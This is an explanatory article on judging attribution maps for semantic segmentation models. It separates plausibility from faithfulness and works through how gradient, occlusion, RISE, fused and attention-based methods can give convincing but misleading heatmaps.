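# Faithfulness and visual plausibility in judging attribution maps for semantic segmentation

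## Segmentation models, attribution maps and the two criteria

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In a street photograph, a segmentation model marks which pixels belong to the road, a car or a pedestrian. Engineers use such models in automated driving, and radiologists and surgeons use them to find the boundaries of anatomical structures in scans. The models are neural networks, some with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular pixel received its label. One common aid is the attribution map, a heatmap over the input image meant to show how much each pixel contributed to a chosen prediction.

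People mostly judge attribution maps by eye. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* that a map can look convincing even though the pixels it highlights do not drive the model's prediction. Researchers call a map plausible if it looks convincing and faithful if the pixels it highlights do drive the prediction. Applying either criterion requires first choosing which prediction the map should explain, which takes some care in segmentation.

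### From an image to a region score

The model receives a colour image $x$, with three colour values at each pixel, and returns a score for every class at every pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 21 classes, that makes just over a million scores. These raw scores, known as logits, can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the logits at one pixel into probabilities that add up to one:

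$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and a pixel has a logit of 2 for rider (a person on a bicycle or motorbike), 1 for person and 0 for road. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model labels the pixel as rider, the class with the highest probability.

In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) note that an image classifier predicts a single set of class probabilities for the whole image. An explanation can therefore concern one number, such as the probability of "dog". A segmentation model produces such a number at every pixel. Drawing a separate map for each pixel would leave the reader with thousands of maps for one class in one image, as Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova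 (2024) observe in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond*.

An explanation therefore needs a target region $M$, the set of output pixels whose prediction the map is meant to explain. $M$ is usually one object or all pixels of one class, but Vinogradova and colleagues also allow a single pixel or the entire image.

The predictions inside $M$ then have to become one number. Vinogradova and colleagues add up the logits of the chosen class over the region. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, divide by the size of the region as well, so that a nearby car and a distant one are on the same scale. The region score, which Sakib and colleagues use in their benchmark, is the model's mean probability for class $c$ over the target region:

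$$s_c(x,M)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M} p_{c,i}(x)$$

Here $p_{c,i}(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $i$, and $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the region. The formula averages the probabilities over the region. Sakib and colleagues add a tiny constant to the divisor $|M|$ to prevent division by zero if the region is empty.

The target region determines which outputs count toward the score, but input pixels outside the region can still affect those outputs. For example, a model might give the four pixels of an image rider probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. If the first three pixels form the target region, the region score is the mean of their probabilities, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80. Painting over the fourth pixel in the input and running the model again might lower those probabilities to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The score would then be 0.50, even though the input pixels in the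 region did not change.

The mean doesn't show which pixels changed label. The third pixel, at 0.3, may well have changed its label, while the first, at 0.7, has certainly kept it. A pixel's rider probability falls when its person logit rises, even if its rider logit is unchanged, so a map for summed logits and a map for the region score explain slightly different quantities.

The mask $M$ can come from the human annotation or from the model's prediction. For each image, Sakib and colleagues take the most frequent foreground class in the human annotation and use its annotated mask. Hoyer and colleagues use the model's predicted mask in their experiments on synthetic images of digits. The two masks differ wherever the model makes mistakes. An annotated mask can include pixels that the model labelled as something else, in which case the score averages over correct and incorrect predictions.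 A predicted mask includes only the pixels that the model assigned to the class, whether correctly or not. To study errors, Hoyer and colleagues take the overlap between the annotated mask of one class and the predicted mask of another, for example the part of an annotated rider that the model labelled as person.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution map gives every input pixel a value, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and so ranks the pixels by supposed importance. Some methods compute the values from gradients, others by covering parts of the image and recording the change in the output. Two criteria apply to the resulting map. Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person, or how well it agrees with what a person would mark. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model's prediction depends on. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023)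 treats a map as more plausible when many of the pixels it marks as important lie inside the object of interest, and as faithful to the extent that the marked pixels are important to the model.

The paper usually cited for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on language models. In it, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined both terms, argued that an explanation can have either quality without the other, and criticized many papers for conflating them. They credited two earlier papers with the distinction and traced the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. In the first of these papers, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) separated descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the underlying model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which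 give up some of that closeness to suit the user. The second, *Attention is not not Explanation*, concerned attention weights, internal quantities of language models that some researchers read as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to critics of this practice that the verdict depends on how one defines explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a practical reason for keeping the two criteria separate. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, will mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, and so may be worse off than with any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

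Some measurements support treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate criteria. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compared eight attribution methods on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the methods that did best on plausibility were not those that did best on faithfulness. For images, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. This doesn't show how many of those explanations were unfaithful, because a faithful map can also explain a mistake.

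Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model and therefore loses information, so there will always be some input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. Proving a method "not faithful" by counterexample is then too easy to be useful. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs. In segmentation, a method might be more faithful for cars than for poles.

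The definition also leaves room for disagreement about what to measure. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the requirement "vague and incomplete" and recasts it as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established measures: how far the score falls when the highlighted features are removed, how much of it remains when only those features are kept, and how well the attribution values predict the effect of small changes. Any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A claim that a map is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

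### Two models and two maps

An invented street scene shows how the criteria combine. A cyclist rides past a parked van, and a cycle-lane symbol is painted on the asphalt beside her. Models A and B both correctly label her as rider, each with a region score of 0.80 over her body. Replacing the bicycle's pixels with a neutral colour lowers model A's score to 0.30 but model B's only to 0.78. Replacing the painted symbol instead lowers model A's score only to 0.79 but model B's to 0.25.

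If one attribution map highlights the bicycle and another highlights the painted symbol, most people would accept the first at once and find the second odd.

| | Model A, which depends on the bicycle | Model B, which depends on the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Map highlighting the bicycle | plausible and faithful | plausible only |
| Map highlighting the symbol | neither | faithful only |

Each map looks the same in both columns, so inspecting it more closely cannot show which column applies. Trusting the bicycle map for model B is the more serious mistake, because an engineer would conclude that the model recognises cyclists by their bicycles and would be surprised when it failed on a road without markings. The same engineer would probably take the symbol map for model B as a fault in the attribution method, even though it reveals the fault in the model. Real maps would spread some weight over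 both the bicycle and the symbol, which is another reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Both the bicycle and the painted symbol are context, meaning input pixels outside the target region that may influence the prediction inside it. Real models depend on context fairly often. Hoyer and colleagues searched street scenes for the smallest part of an object's surroundings that a network needs to keep its prediction. Bicycles held 22% of the resulting heat for correctly labelled riders and 10% for riders the network had mistaken for a person. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased single objects from photographs, filled the gaps with synthetic background and ran a segmentation model on the result. Erasing a car noticeably changed the accuracy of road segmentation in 21% of cases and sidewalk segmentation in 22%.

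Some claims rest on weaker evidence. Vinogradova and colleagues show a heatmap for the class sky that is hottest on a tree, and say the tree "may be highly informative", but they report no experiment in which they altered it. The survey by Gipiškis and colleagues presents the same picture as demonstrating that the model detects the sky primarily because of the nearby trees. That may be true, but a heatmap alone cannot establish it.

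The receptive field of an output pixel is the only part of the input that can affect it under the model's architecture. Vinogradova and colleagues warn that their own maps can extend past the receptive field of the pixel under study, because the method adds up internal activations from the whole image. Highlighting outside the receptive field cannot reflect any influence on that pixel's prediction, however plausible it looks.

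### What the output already shows

An attribution map that highlights the dog adds information to a classifier's output, because the label "dog" doesn't include a location. A segmentation model's output already outlines the dog, so an attribution map that traces the same outline repeats the output without showing why those pixels received that label. In the street scene, a neat silhouette of the cyclist would not show whether the label depended on her posture, her bicycle or the paint on the road.

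Vinogradova and colleagues found that their heatmaps looked more like the predicted mask the closer to the network's output they were computed. There is no agreement on what a good map should look like. Gipiškis and colleagues ask whether it should cover the whole object or only its boundary, and whether the most important features might lie outside the object. They say classification has at least some candidates for a good explanation, which makes studies with human judges easier to set up.

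Evaluators therefore need controls, which are pixel rankings made without analyzing how the model depends on its input. The simplest control is to pick the same number of pixels at random. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, with random order in image classification. The test removes pixels step by step and measures the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A smaller area means the probability falls faster. Over 200 test images, the area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 for random order. However, a map that merely covered the signing hand would probably have beaten random order too.

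Segmentation allows a stricter control, the mask copy, which is a map that repeats the model's own predicted mask. A mask copy will often look excellent, and it may also do well when the pixels it highlights are deleted, because an object's own pixels usually matter to its label. An attribution map that cannot beat the mask copy gives the reader no evidence beyond the segmentation itself.

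## How attribution maps are computed and where each method can mislead

Attribution methods for segmentation use gradients or perturbations. Gradient methods use derivatives inside the network to estimate how strongly the prediction would respond to a small change. Perturbation methods cover part of the image, run the model again and record how much the prediction changes. A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas a perturbation map can need thousands of runs. Software then usually enlarges and rescales the map before displaying it, which can change its appearance considerably.

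### Seg-Grad-CAM

Vinogradova and colleagues proposed Seg-Grad-CAM in 2020 as an extension of Grad-CAM, the gradient method for image classifiers. Both methods use the internal layers of a convolutional network, each of which holds a stack of grids called channels. Each channel detects a pattern, and the number at each grid location, called the activation, is high where the image contains that pattern. One channel might be active wherever there is a wheel, and another along vertical edges.

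The calculation has six steps:

1. Run the model and add up the logits of the chosen class over the target region $M$.
2. Choose a layer and compute the gradient of that sum with respect to every activation in the layer. The gradient is the rate at which the sum would change if the activation rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all locations of each channel, which leaves one weight per channel.
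4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together.
5. Set negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. This operation is called ReLU.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In symbols, steps 1 to 5 are

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in M} z^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

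where $A^k$ is channel $k$, $N$ is its number of locations, and $z^c_{ij}$ is the logit of class $c$ at output pixel $(i,j)$.

Averaging the gradients discards their locations. Suppose a layer has one channel with two locations, left and right, and both activations are 4. The gradient is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so a small change on the right would not affect the prediction. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activations gives a map of (2, 2). The right location is as bright as the left even though its gradient is zero.

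If the street scene with the cyclist also had a second bicycle leaning against a wall across the road, a channel that responds to wheels would be active at both bicycles. If the cyclist's label depended on the wheels beneath her, the channel's weight would be positive, and Seg-Grad-CAM would highlight the wheels of both bicycles. An engineer might then conclude that the model uses the parked bicycle to label the cyclist.

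Averaging gradients can also hide evidence. If the gradients at two locations are 1 and −1, the weight is zero and the map is blank, even though the prediction is sensitive to both locations.

The effect can be drastic. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, trained networks on driving scenes from a camera that records 25 bands of light. In their Seg-Grad-CAM map of one scene for the road markings class, nearly every pixel appeared to contribute. The map looked far more sensible when they left out the averaging.

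### Heat outside the receptive field

The parked bicycle could in principle affect the cyclist's label, but other highlighted pixels cannot, because an output pixel depends only on the input pixels in its receptive field. For example, if a network has three layers and each combines every location with its eight immediate neighbours, the receptive field of an output pixel is a square of 7 by 7 input pixels. Changing the colour of an input pixel outside that square has no effect on the output pixel's logits. An input pixel can affect a target region only if it lies in the receptive field of at least one of the region's pixels.

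Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight pixels outside this area because the explained pixel determines only the channel weights. Vinogradova and colleagues concede this about a map that explains a single pixel of the class "flat" in a street scene. They still find that the highlighted region "seems plausible" because it mostly covers similar pixels of the same class.

As a remedy, they suggest truncating the heatmap to the regions directly relevant to $M$. Truncating at the edge of the receptive field would remove the impossible heat outside it but leave mistakes inside it. In the example with two locations, the right location could lie well within the receptive field and still be highlighted wrongly.

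The receptive-field argument also rules out less in newer networks. A transformer can combine information from the whole image within a single layer, so every output pixel's receptive field may be the entire image. In that case, the architecture doesn't rule out any input pixels, and only an experiment can show which ones matter.

### Why maps from late layers look like the output

Seg-Grad-CAM leaves the choice of layer to the user. Vinogradova and colleagues tried several layers of a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it to full resolution. Maps from the first layers showed edge-like structures. They found the coarsest layers, called the bottleneck, more informative than layers near the output. From the bottleneck to the last layer, the maps increasingly resembled the output mask.

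A short calculation explains the resemblance at the last layer. In the U-Net that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues use, the final layer computes each pixel's logit from 32 channels at that same pixel, as a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$z^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}+b^c$$

The gradient of the summed logits with respect to channel $k$ is therefore $w^c_k$ at locations inside $M$ and zero elsewhere. Averaged over all $N$ locations, it becomes $w^c_k|M|/N$. Putting these weights into the formula for Seg-Grad-CAM gives

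$$L^c_{ij}=\frac{|M|}{N}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^c_{ij}-b^c\big)$$

This is the model's logit map for the class, shifted by a constant, with negative values removed. The target region affects only the factor that multiplies the map, and that factor disappears when software rescales the map to between 0 and 1, so a map for the cyclist's helmet would look identical to a map for her whole body.

A map computed from a layer near the output looks excellent whenever the segmentation is good, but it gives the reader no more information than a copy of the predicted mask. Visual comparison is therefore a poor way to choose a layer, because the neatest map tends to come from a layer near the output.

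### Elementwise products

In *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023), Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau proposed keeping the gradients' locations. They argue that if the target region is in the bottom right corner, the top left corner is unlikely to have affected it, yet Seg-Grad-CAM gives both corners of a channel the same weight. Following HiResCAM, a method for classifiers, they multiply each activation by its own gradient. In the example with two locations, the map becomes (4 × 1, 4 × 0) = (4, 0), so the right location no longer has any heat. Locations that cannot affect the target region also lose their heat, because the gradient there is exactly zero.

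Seg-XRes-CAM adds a pooling window, which replaces the gradients in each block of locations with their mean or their maximum:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}\Big[\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in M} z^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k}\Big]\Big]\odot A^k\Big)$$

Here Pool is the pooling operation, Up restores the original grid size, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids location by location. A window of one location gives the plain elementwise product. With mean pooling, a window as large as the grid reproduces Seg-Grad-CAM. The table shows the results for a row of four locations with activations of 4 and gradients of (1, 0, 0, 0), if upsampling repeats each pooled value.

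| Window | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 location | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 locations | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 0, 0) |
| 4 locations | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 4, 4) |

Any pooling window larger than one location spreads heat to neighbours whose gradient is zero. Hasany and colleagues still have a reason to pool, because they found their maps so fine that the highlighted pixels were often not enough to support the prediction. In their few sample images, max pooling seemed more reliable than mean pooling, and it also highlighted more of the image. They list the layer, the window size and the type of pooling as user choices, so a user could pick whichever settings produce the best-looking map.

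*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) presents Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM, which is nearly the same as Seg-XRes-CAM. It uses the raw gradients without pooling, so it corresponds to Seg-XRes-CAM with a window of one location. The paper applies it to street scenes, dental X-rays and kidney scans. For the class car, its map highlighted only pixels related to cars, while Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the street.

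Both papers support the change mainly with pictures. Hasany and colleagues compare their maps by eye with those of a perturbation method, and Rheude and colleagues leave quantitative tests to future work. Rheude and colleagues also describe a case in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart when a classifier had detected a collapsed lung, and object that the network "should look at the lung instead". This doesn't show that the map was wrong, because the network may have used the heart anyway. The better argument for the elementwise product is that, by construction, it no longer highlights locations whose gradient is zero.

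The product doesn't fix the problem with late layers. At the last layer of the U-Net above, the gradient is zero outside $M$, so the map equals the shifted and clipped logits inside $M$ and zero elsewhere. If $M$ is the predicted mask, the map is a copy of that mask with some shading.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues apply a stricter criterion they call conservativeness, which requires a map's values to add up to the logit of the output pixel it explains. Suppose the logit equals the left activation, 4. The elementwise map (4, 0) adds up to 4. If the right activation were 2 instead of 4, Seg-Grad-CAM would give (2, 1), which adds up to only 3. The researchers show that averaging and pooling both break conservativeness. Clipping negative values also breaks it and discards the regions that count against the class. Even the unpooled product is conservative only if the network's nonlinear layers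 behave almost linearly, which they say does not generally hold for networks like the U-Net.

Conservativeness makes maps from different networks easier to compare, as intended, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. When both activations are 4, the misleading Seg-Grad-CAM map (2, 2) also adds up to 4, even though it places half of the credit in the wrong location.

### What a gradient cannot show about removal

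A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, while removing a pixel is a large change. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that gradient-based sensitivity analysis explains the change in a prediction rather than the prediction itself.

The elementwise product of gradient and activation can be smaller or larger than the effect of removing the activation. Suppose a logit rises with an activation until both reach 1, then stays level. At an activation of 4, the gradient and the product are both zero, but removing the activation would lower the logit from 1 to 0. Now suppose the logit stays at 0 until the activation reaches 3.9, then rises ten times as fast as the activation. At 4, the logit is also 1, but the gradient is 10 and the product is 40, although removing the activation would again lower the logit by only 1.

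Gradients in deep networks can also be erratic. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls plain gradient explanations suboptimal for current models because of abrupt jumps in the explanation and gradient shattering, in which gradients vary so irregularly that they resemble noise. The CAM methods work at an inner layer, which avoids propagating the gradient all the way back to the pixels.

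However, each activation at the bottleneck summarises a wide patch of the image, and enlarging the map assigns its score to the pixels directly beneath it, even though the evidence may have been elsewhere in the patch. Deleting those pixels would also change neighbouring activations, because their patches overlap with this one. A bright spot on a bottleneck map is therefore at best a rough indication of which pixels to test.

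### Occlusion on a grid

Occlusion measures the effect of a large change directly. The method divides the image into cells, covers one cell at a time and runs the model again. Each cell's value is the resulting drop in the score:

$$A_r(j)=s_c(x,M)-s_c(x^{(j)},M)$$

Here $x^{(j)}$ is the image with cell $j$ covered. If covering the painted symbol lowers the cyclist's region score from 0.80 to 0.25, its cell gets a value of 0.55. The calculation uses only the model's input and output, so it works with any type of model.

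Sakib and colleagues use such a map in their benchmark, dividing each image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid. Each of the 196 cells measures 16 by 16 pixels and requires its own altered image, so the model must run 197 times, including once on the original. Halving the side length of the cells would quadruple the number of altered images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, considers occlusion feasible only for selected patches of an image because it requires so many runs.

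All pixels in a cell receive the same value, so the map cannot distinguish them. If a cell contains a thin pole and a piece of sky, covering the cell removes both, and the pole's effect is also attributed to the sky. Sakib and colleagues report that fixed grids can miss thin structures and make the map look blocky and over-smoothed. The pathology review warns that smaller cells can amplify noise, while large cells remove several features at once.

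The choice of cell size has also depended on how the map looks. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method for classifiers, tested patches from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and chose 35 by 35 as a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That size may suit a figure, but the network does not necessarily use evidence of that size.

The drop in the score also depends on what covers the cell. A grey square or a patch of solid colour may itself affect the model's output, and the pathology review notes that such patches create tissue textures that do not occur in nature.

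Grid occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. Suppose the cyclist's two wheels lie in different cells, and the region score is 0.80 if at least one wheel is visible and 0.30 if neither is. Covering either wheel alone doesn't change the score, so grid occlusion gives each a value of zero, even though covering both would lower the score by 0.50. Large objects with a uniform texture, such as roads or forests, probably contain a lot of redundant evidence.

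### RISE

RISE covers many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed it for classifiers. Each run uses a random mask that keeps some parts of the image and dims others, and the class probability on the masked image becomes the weight of that mask. The attribution map is the weighted average of all the masks:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, m_i(\lambda)$$

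Here $m_i(\lambda)$ is the value of mask $i$ at pixel $\lambda$ (from 0 for fully dimmed to 1 for fully visible), $w_i$ is the weight of the mask, $n$ is the number of masks, and $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the average mask value. A pixel scores highly if the prediction tends to persist when that pixel is visible.

For segmentation, Hasany and colleagues use the Dice score as the weight. The Dice score measures the overlap between two masks as twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas, so identical masks score 1. They compute it within the target region, between the predictions for the masked and original images. They use 2000 masks per map, as does *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024), which compares RISE with a method that searches for a sufficient part of the image. A Dice score computed from the final labels ignores changes in confidence. If the rider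 probability fell from 0.95 to 0.55 at every pixel, the score would still be 1.

RISE can detect redundant evidence, but it underestimates it. Suppose each mask shows each wheel independently with probability one half, and use the region score as the weight to keep the arithmetic simple. The score is 0.80 whenever the front wheel is visible, so the wheel's value is 0.80. A patch of sky with no influence gets the average score over all masks. At least one wheel is visible in three quarters of them, so this average is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.675, which is 0.125 below the wheel's value. If the model had depended on the front wheel alone, the sky's value would have been 0.55 and the difference 0.25. The second wheel halves the difference, and a third interchangeable cue would halve it again.

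*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a mathematical comparison of removal-based methods, shows that a pixel's RISE value is the mean prediction when that pixel is included, if the softened mask edges are ignored. It is not the effect of removing the pixel. In the example, the sky scored 0.675 although it contributed nothing. Only differences between pixels are informative, so a value of 0.675 does not mean that the pixel accounts for most of the prediction.

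A RISE map is an average of smooth masks, so it will be smooth whether or not the model's dependence on the image is. Petsiuk and colleagues make the masks by drawing small random grids, enlarging them with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values gradually, and shifting them by a random number of pixels. They have two sound reasons for not covering pixels independently. Independent covering can disturb the model in unnatural ways, and it would take far more samples to explore all the possible masks.

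A RISE map with 2000 masks takes about ten times as many model runs as occlusion on a grid of 196 cells. Hasany and colleagues note that processing masks in batches saves time, and that using fewer masks tends to produce spurious maps. Methods such as the grid saliency of Hoyer and colleagues optimize a mask instead of drawing masks at random, but this can also take a lot of computation.

### Upsampling, scaling and redrawing

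An occlusion map with 196 cells contains 196 measurements. Enlarging it to 224 by 224 pixels produces 50,176 values by interpolating between those measurements. If one cell has the value 0 and its neighbour 1, bilinear interpolation draws a ramp between their centres, with 0.5 halfway. The actual boundary could be sharp and could be anywhere in the two cells, even though the ramp makes importance appear to decline gradually.

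The same applies to maps from a network's bottleneck. Rheude and colleagues report that their method fails on very small input images because the deepest grid loses too much detail. Upsampling still produces a smooth heatmap from such a grid. Small inputs are common for three-dimensional medical scans, where memory is limited.

The title of the 2024 paper *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* states its finding. "Segmentation" here means dividing the image into pieces to cover. The paper blurs its masks with a Gaussian filter to make them about as smooth as bilinear enlargement would. If these choices matter more than the method, a comparison of two perturbation methods needs to use the same pieces and smoothing for both.

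Scaling removes information about strength. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in a map and divides by the range:

$$A'=\frac{A-\min A}{\max A-\min A}$$

Scaling converts score drops of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 to 0, 0.5 and 1, and it converts drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the same values. The map for an image in which no cell had an appreciable effect can therefore look identical to the map for one in which the cells had a large effect.

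Min-max scaling can also make irrelevant pixels look relevant. Suppose covering one cell raises the score by 0.1, covering another has no effect, and covering a third lowers it by 0.4. Scaling turns their values of −0.1, 0 and 0.4 into 0, 0.2 and 1, so the cell with no effect now appears mildly important. Setting negative values to zero first would prevent this, but it would hide the cell that counts against the class. Scaling preserves the ranking of the pixels, so tests that use only the ranking are unaffected. However, a fixed cutoff, such as the 0.2 that Hasany and colleagues apply to their maps, selects pixels relative to the strongest value in each map.

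Some post-processing uses a second model. *SAM-Sode* (2026) explains a detector of tiny bacteria, whose ordinary attribution maps are fragmented and spill into the background. It passes the highlighted points to the Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM 3), a general model that outlines objects in response to prompts such as points and boxes, and keeps only the points whose outlines pass thresholds for quality and overlap. The paper reports that the refined map better matches the intuition of human experts, which is a gain in plausibility. But the outlines come from SAM 3, which had no part in the detector's decision, so a cleaner shape is not evidence that the detector used that shape.

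### Dual-Evidence Attribution

Gradient maps are detailed but describe only small changes, and occlusion maps measure large changes but are coarse. Sakib and colleagues combine them in Dual-Evidence Attribution (2026). They compute an elementwise gradient map $A_g$, which corresponds to Seg-XRes-CAM, and a grid occlusion map $A_r$, and scale both to lie between 0 and 1. The combined map is

$$A_f=aA_g(1+bA_r)+(1-a)A_r$$

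with $a=0.65$ and $b=0.35$ by default. The product of the two maps adds weight where they agree. The last term preserves occlusion evidence where the gradient is weak. Three pixels show how this works out.

| Evidence | $A_g$ | $A_r$ | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 |
| Occlusion only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.52 × 1.28 + 0.28 ≈ 0.95 |

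When gradient and occlusion evidence agree, the combined score is about 0.15 higher than the sum of the two separate values (0.80). Gradient evidence still counts for almost twice as much as occlusion evidence when only one is present. A pixel with a gradient value of 0.5 and no occlusion effect scores 0.33, so it outranks the pixel with an occlusion value of 0.8.

That ordering is hard to defend if the aim is to show what the prediction depends on. Covering the cell of the pixel with only occlusion evidence lowered the score, while covering the cell of the pixel with only gradient evidence made no difference, although redundancy could explain that. Suppose the model that labels the cyclist by the painted symbol has a locally flat response to the symbol, so the gradient there is zero. Occlusion would find the symbol, but the combined map would rank it below pixels with only a moderate gradient.

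Sakib and colleagues describe the interaction as a gate that also weakens pixels favoured by only one source, but in the formula it only adds to a pixel's value. A pixel with gradient evidence keeps 65% of its value where the occlusion map is zero, and looks weaker only in comparison with other pixels. Separate scaling also hides the size of the occlusion effect. An occlusion value of 0.8 means 80% of the largest drop in that image, whether that drop is 0.5 or 0.005.

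The parameter $a$ adjusts the weights. At $a=0.5$, each source counts the same when it is the only one present. Sakib and colleagues found that the combination beat the elementwise gradient map in their deletion test for values of $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8, although the occlusion map alone did better than both. Compared with occlusion alone, the combination shows finer detail inside objects and is more stable under small changes to the image. It also requires the computation that occlusion does, and in some of their failure cases it missed thin structures or highlighted textured surroundings.

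### Transformers and promptable models

The CAM methods were developed for convolutional networks, but they can be applied to some transformers. Hasany and colleagues, for example, used Seg-XRes-CAM on a segmentation model with a transformer encoder. Transformers divide the image into patches, represent each as a token, and compute attention weights that determine how much each token takes from the others. These weights already resemble an explanation, and attention rollout multiplies the tables of attention weights from successive layers to estimate how much each initial token contributes to the final ones.

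*CanopyFormer* (Fernando, Ginige and colleagues, 2026) adapts rollout to SegFormer, a segmentation transformer used here to map forests from the air. Rollout requires square attention tables, with the same tokens along both sides. SegFormer merges tokens along one side in its first three stages to save computation, so only the fourth stage has square tables. In that stage, a 256-by-256-pixel image is reduced to an 8-by-8 grid of tokens. The method multiplies each attention value by the gradient of the total predicted forest probability with respect to that value, sets negative products to zero, and multiplies the two layers' tables together. It then enlarges the resulting 64 values to the full image size, so each covers a 32-by-32-pixel patch.

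Leaving out three stages could omit much of what the network does. Fernando and colleagues checked this by correlating each stage's attention with the annotated forest masks. The correlation was 0.52 for the last stage and at most 0.19 for the others, and they conclude that leaving out the other stages mainly removes signal unrelated to the mask. However, attention unrelated to the mask can still affect the prediction, so the check supports the plausibility of the remaining map but does not establish whether it is faithful.

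Fernando and colleagues also trained the network to make its rollout map match the annotated forest. The share of forest covered by highlighted pixels rose from 0.03 to 0.75, with a small loss in accuracy. However, replacing the most-attended quarter of the patches lowered the predicted forest probability by only 12.1%, compared with 33.0% for randomly chosen patches. Without the extra training, attention did about as well as random choice. The extra training had produced a convincing map whose ranking was worse than chance at finding influential patches. They suggest that redundancy may explain the poor ranking, because the map covers the interior of the canopy, where neighbouring patches support the same prediction. They did not test this explanation, and the deletion results come from a single training run of each model.

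Few-shot segmentation models receive a few annotated example images and segment the same kind of object in a new image. In *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025) ask which pixels of the example images the prediction depended on. Their method, Affinity Explainer, uses the similarity scores that the model computes between locations in the new image and locations in the examples. It normalizes the scores, averages them over the target region and enlarges the result, without using gradients or perturbations.

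Gradient methods often cannot be used on these models. Some models contain steps, such as clustering, that have no usable gradient, and a Grad-CAM map has the shape of an internal layer, which may not line up with the example images. De Marinis and colleagues adapted several other methods and compared them with a control that returns the example's annotated mask with a little noise. Most of the methods did not beat this control, but Affinity Explainer did on the four models whose predictions depend mainly on matching. Like the CAM methods, it assigns each score to the pixels under a grid location and ignores the wider receptive field.

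Affinity Explainer is less effective on GF-SAM and Matcher, two models that use matching only to choose prompts for the Segment Anything Model, whose decoder then draws the object's outline by itself. On these models, the noisy mask beat Affinity Explainer in seven of the eight comparisons that kept only the top 1% of example pixels. De Marinis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the decision is made largely in the decoder, which their map does not cover.

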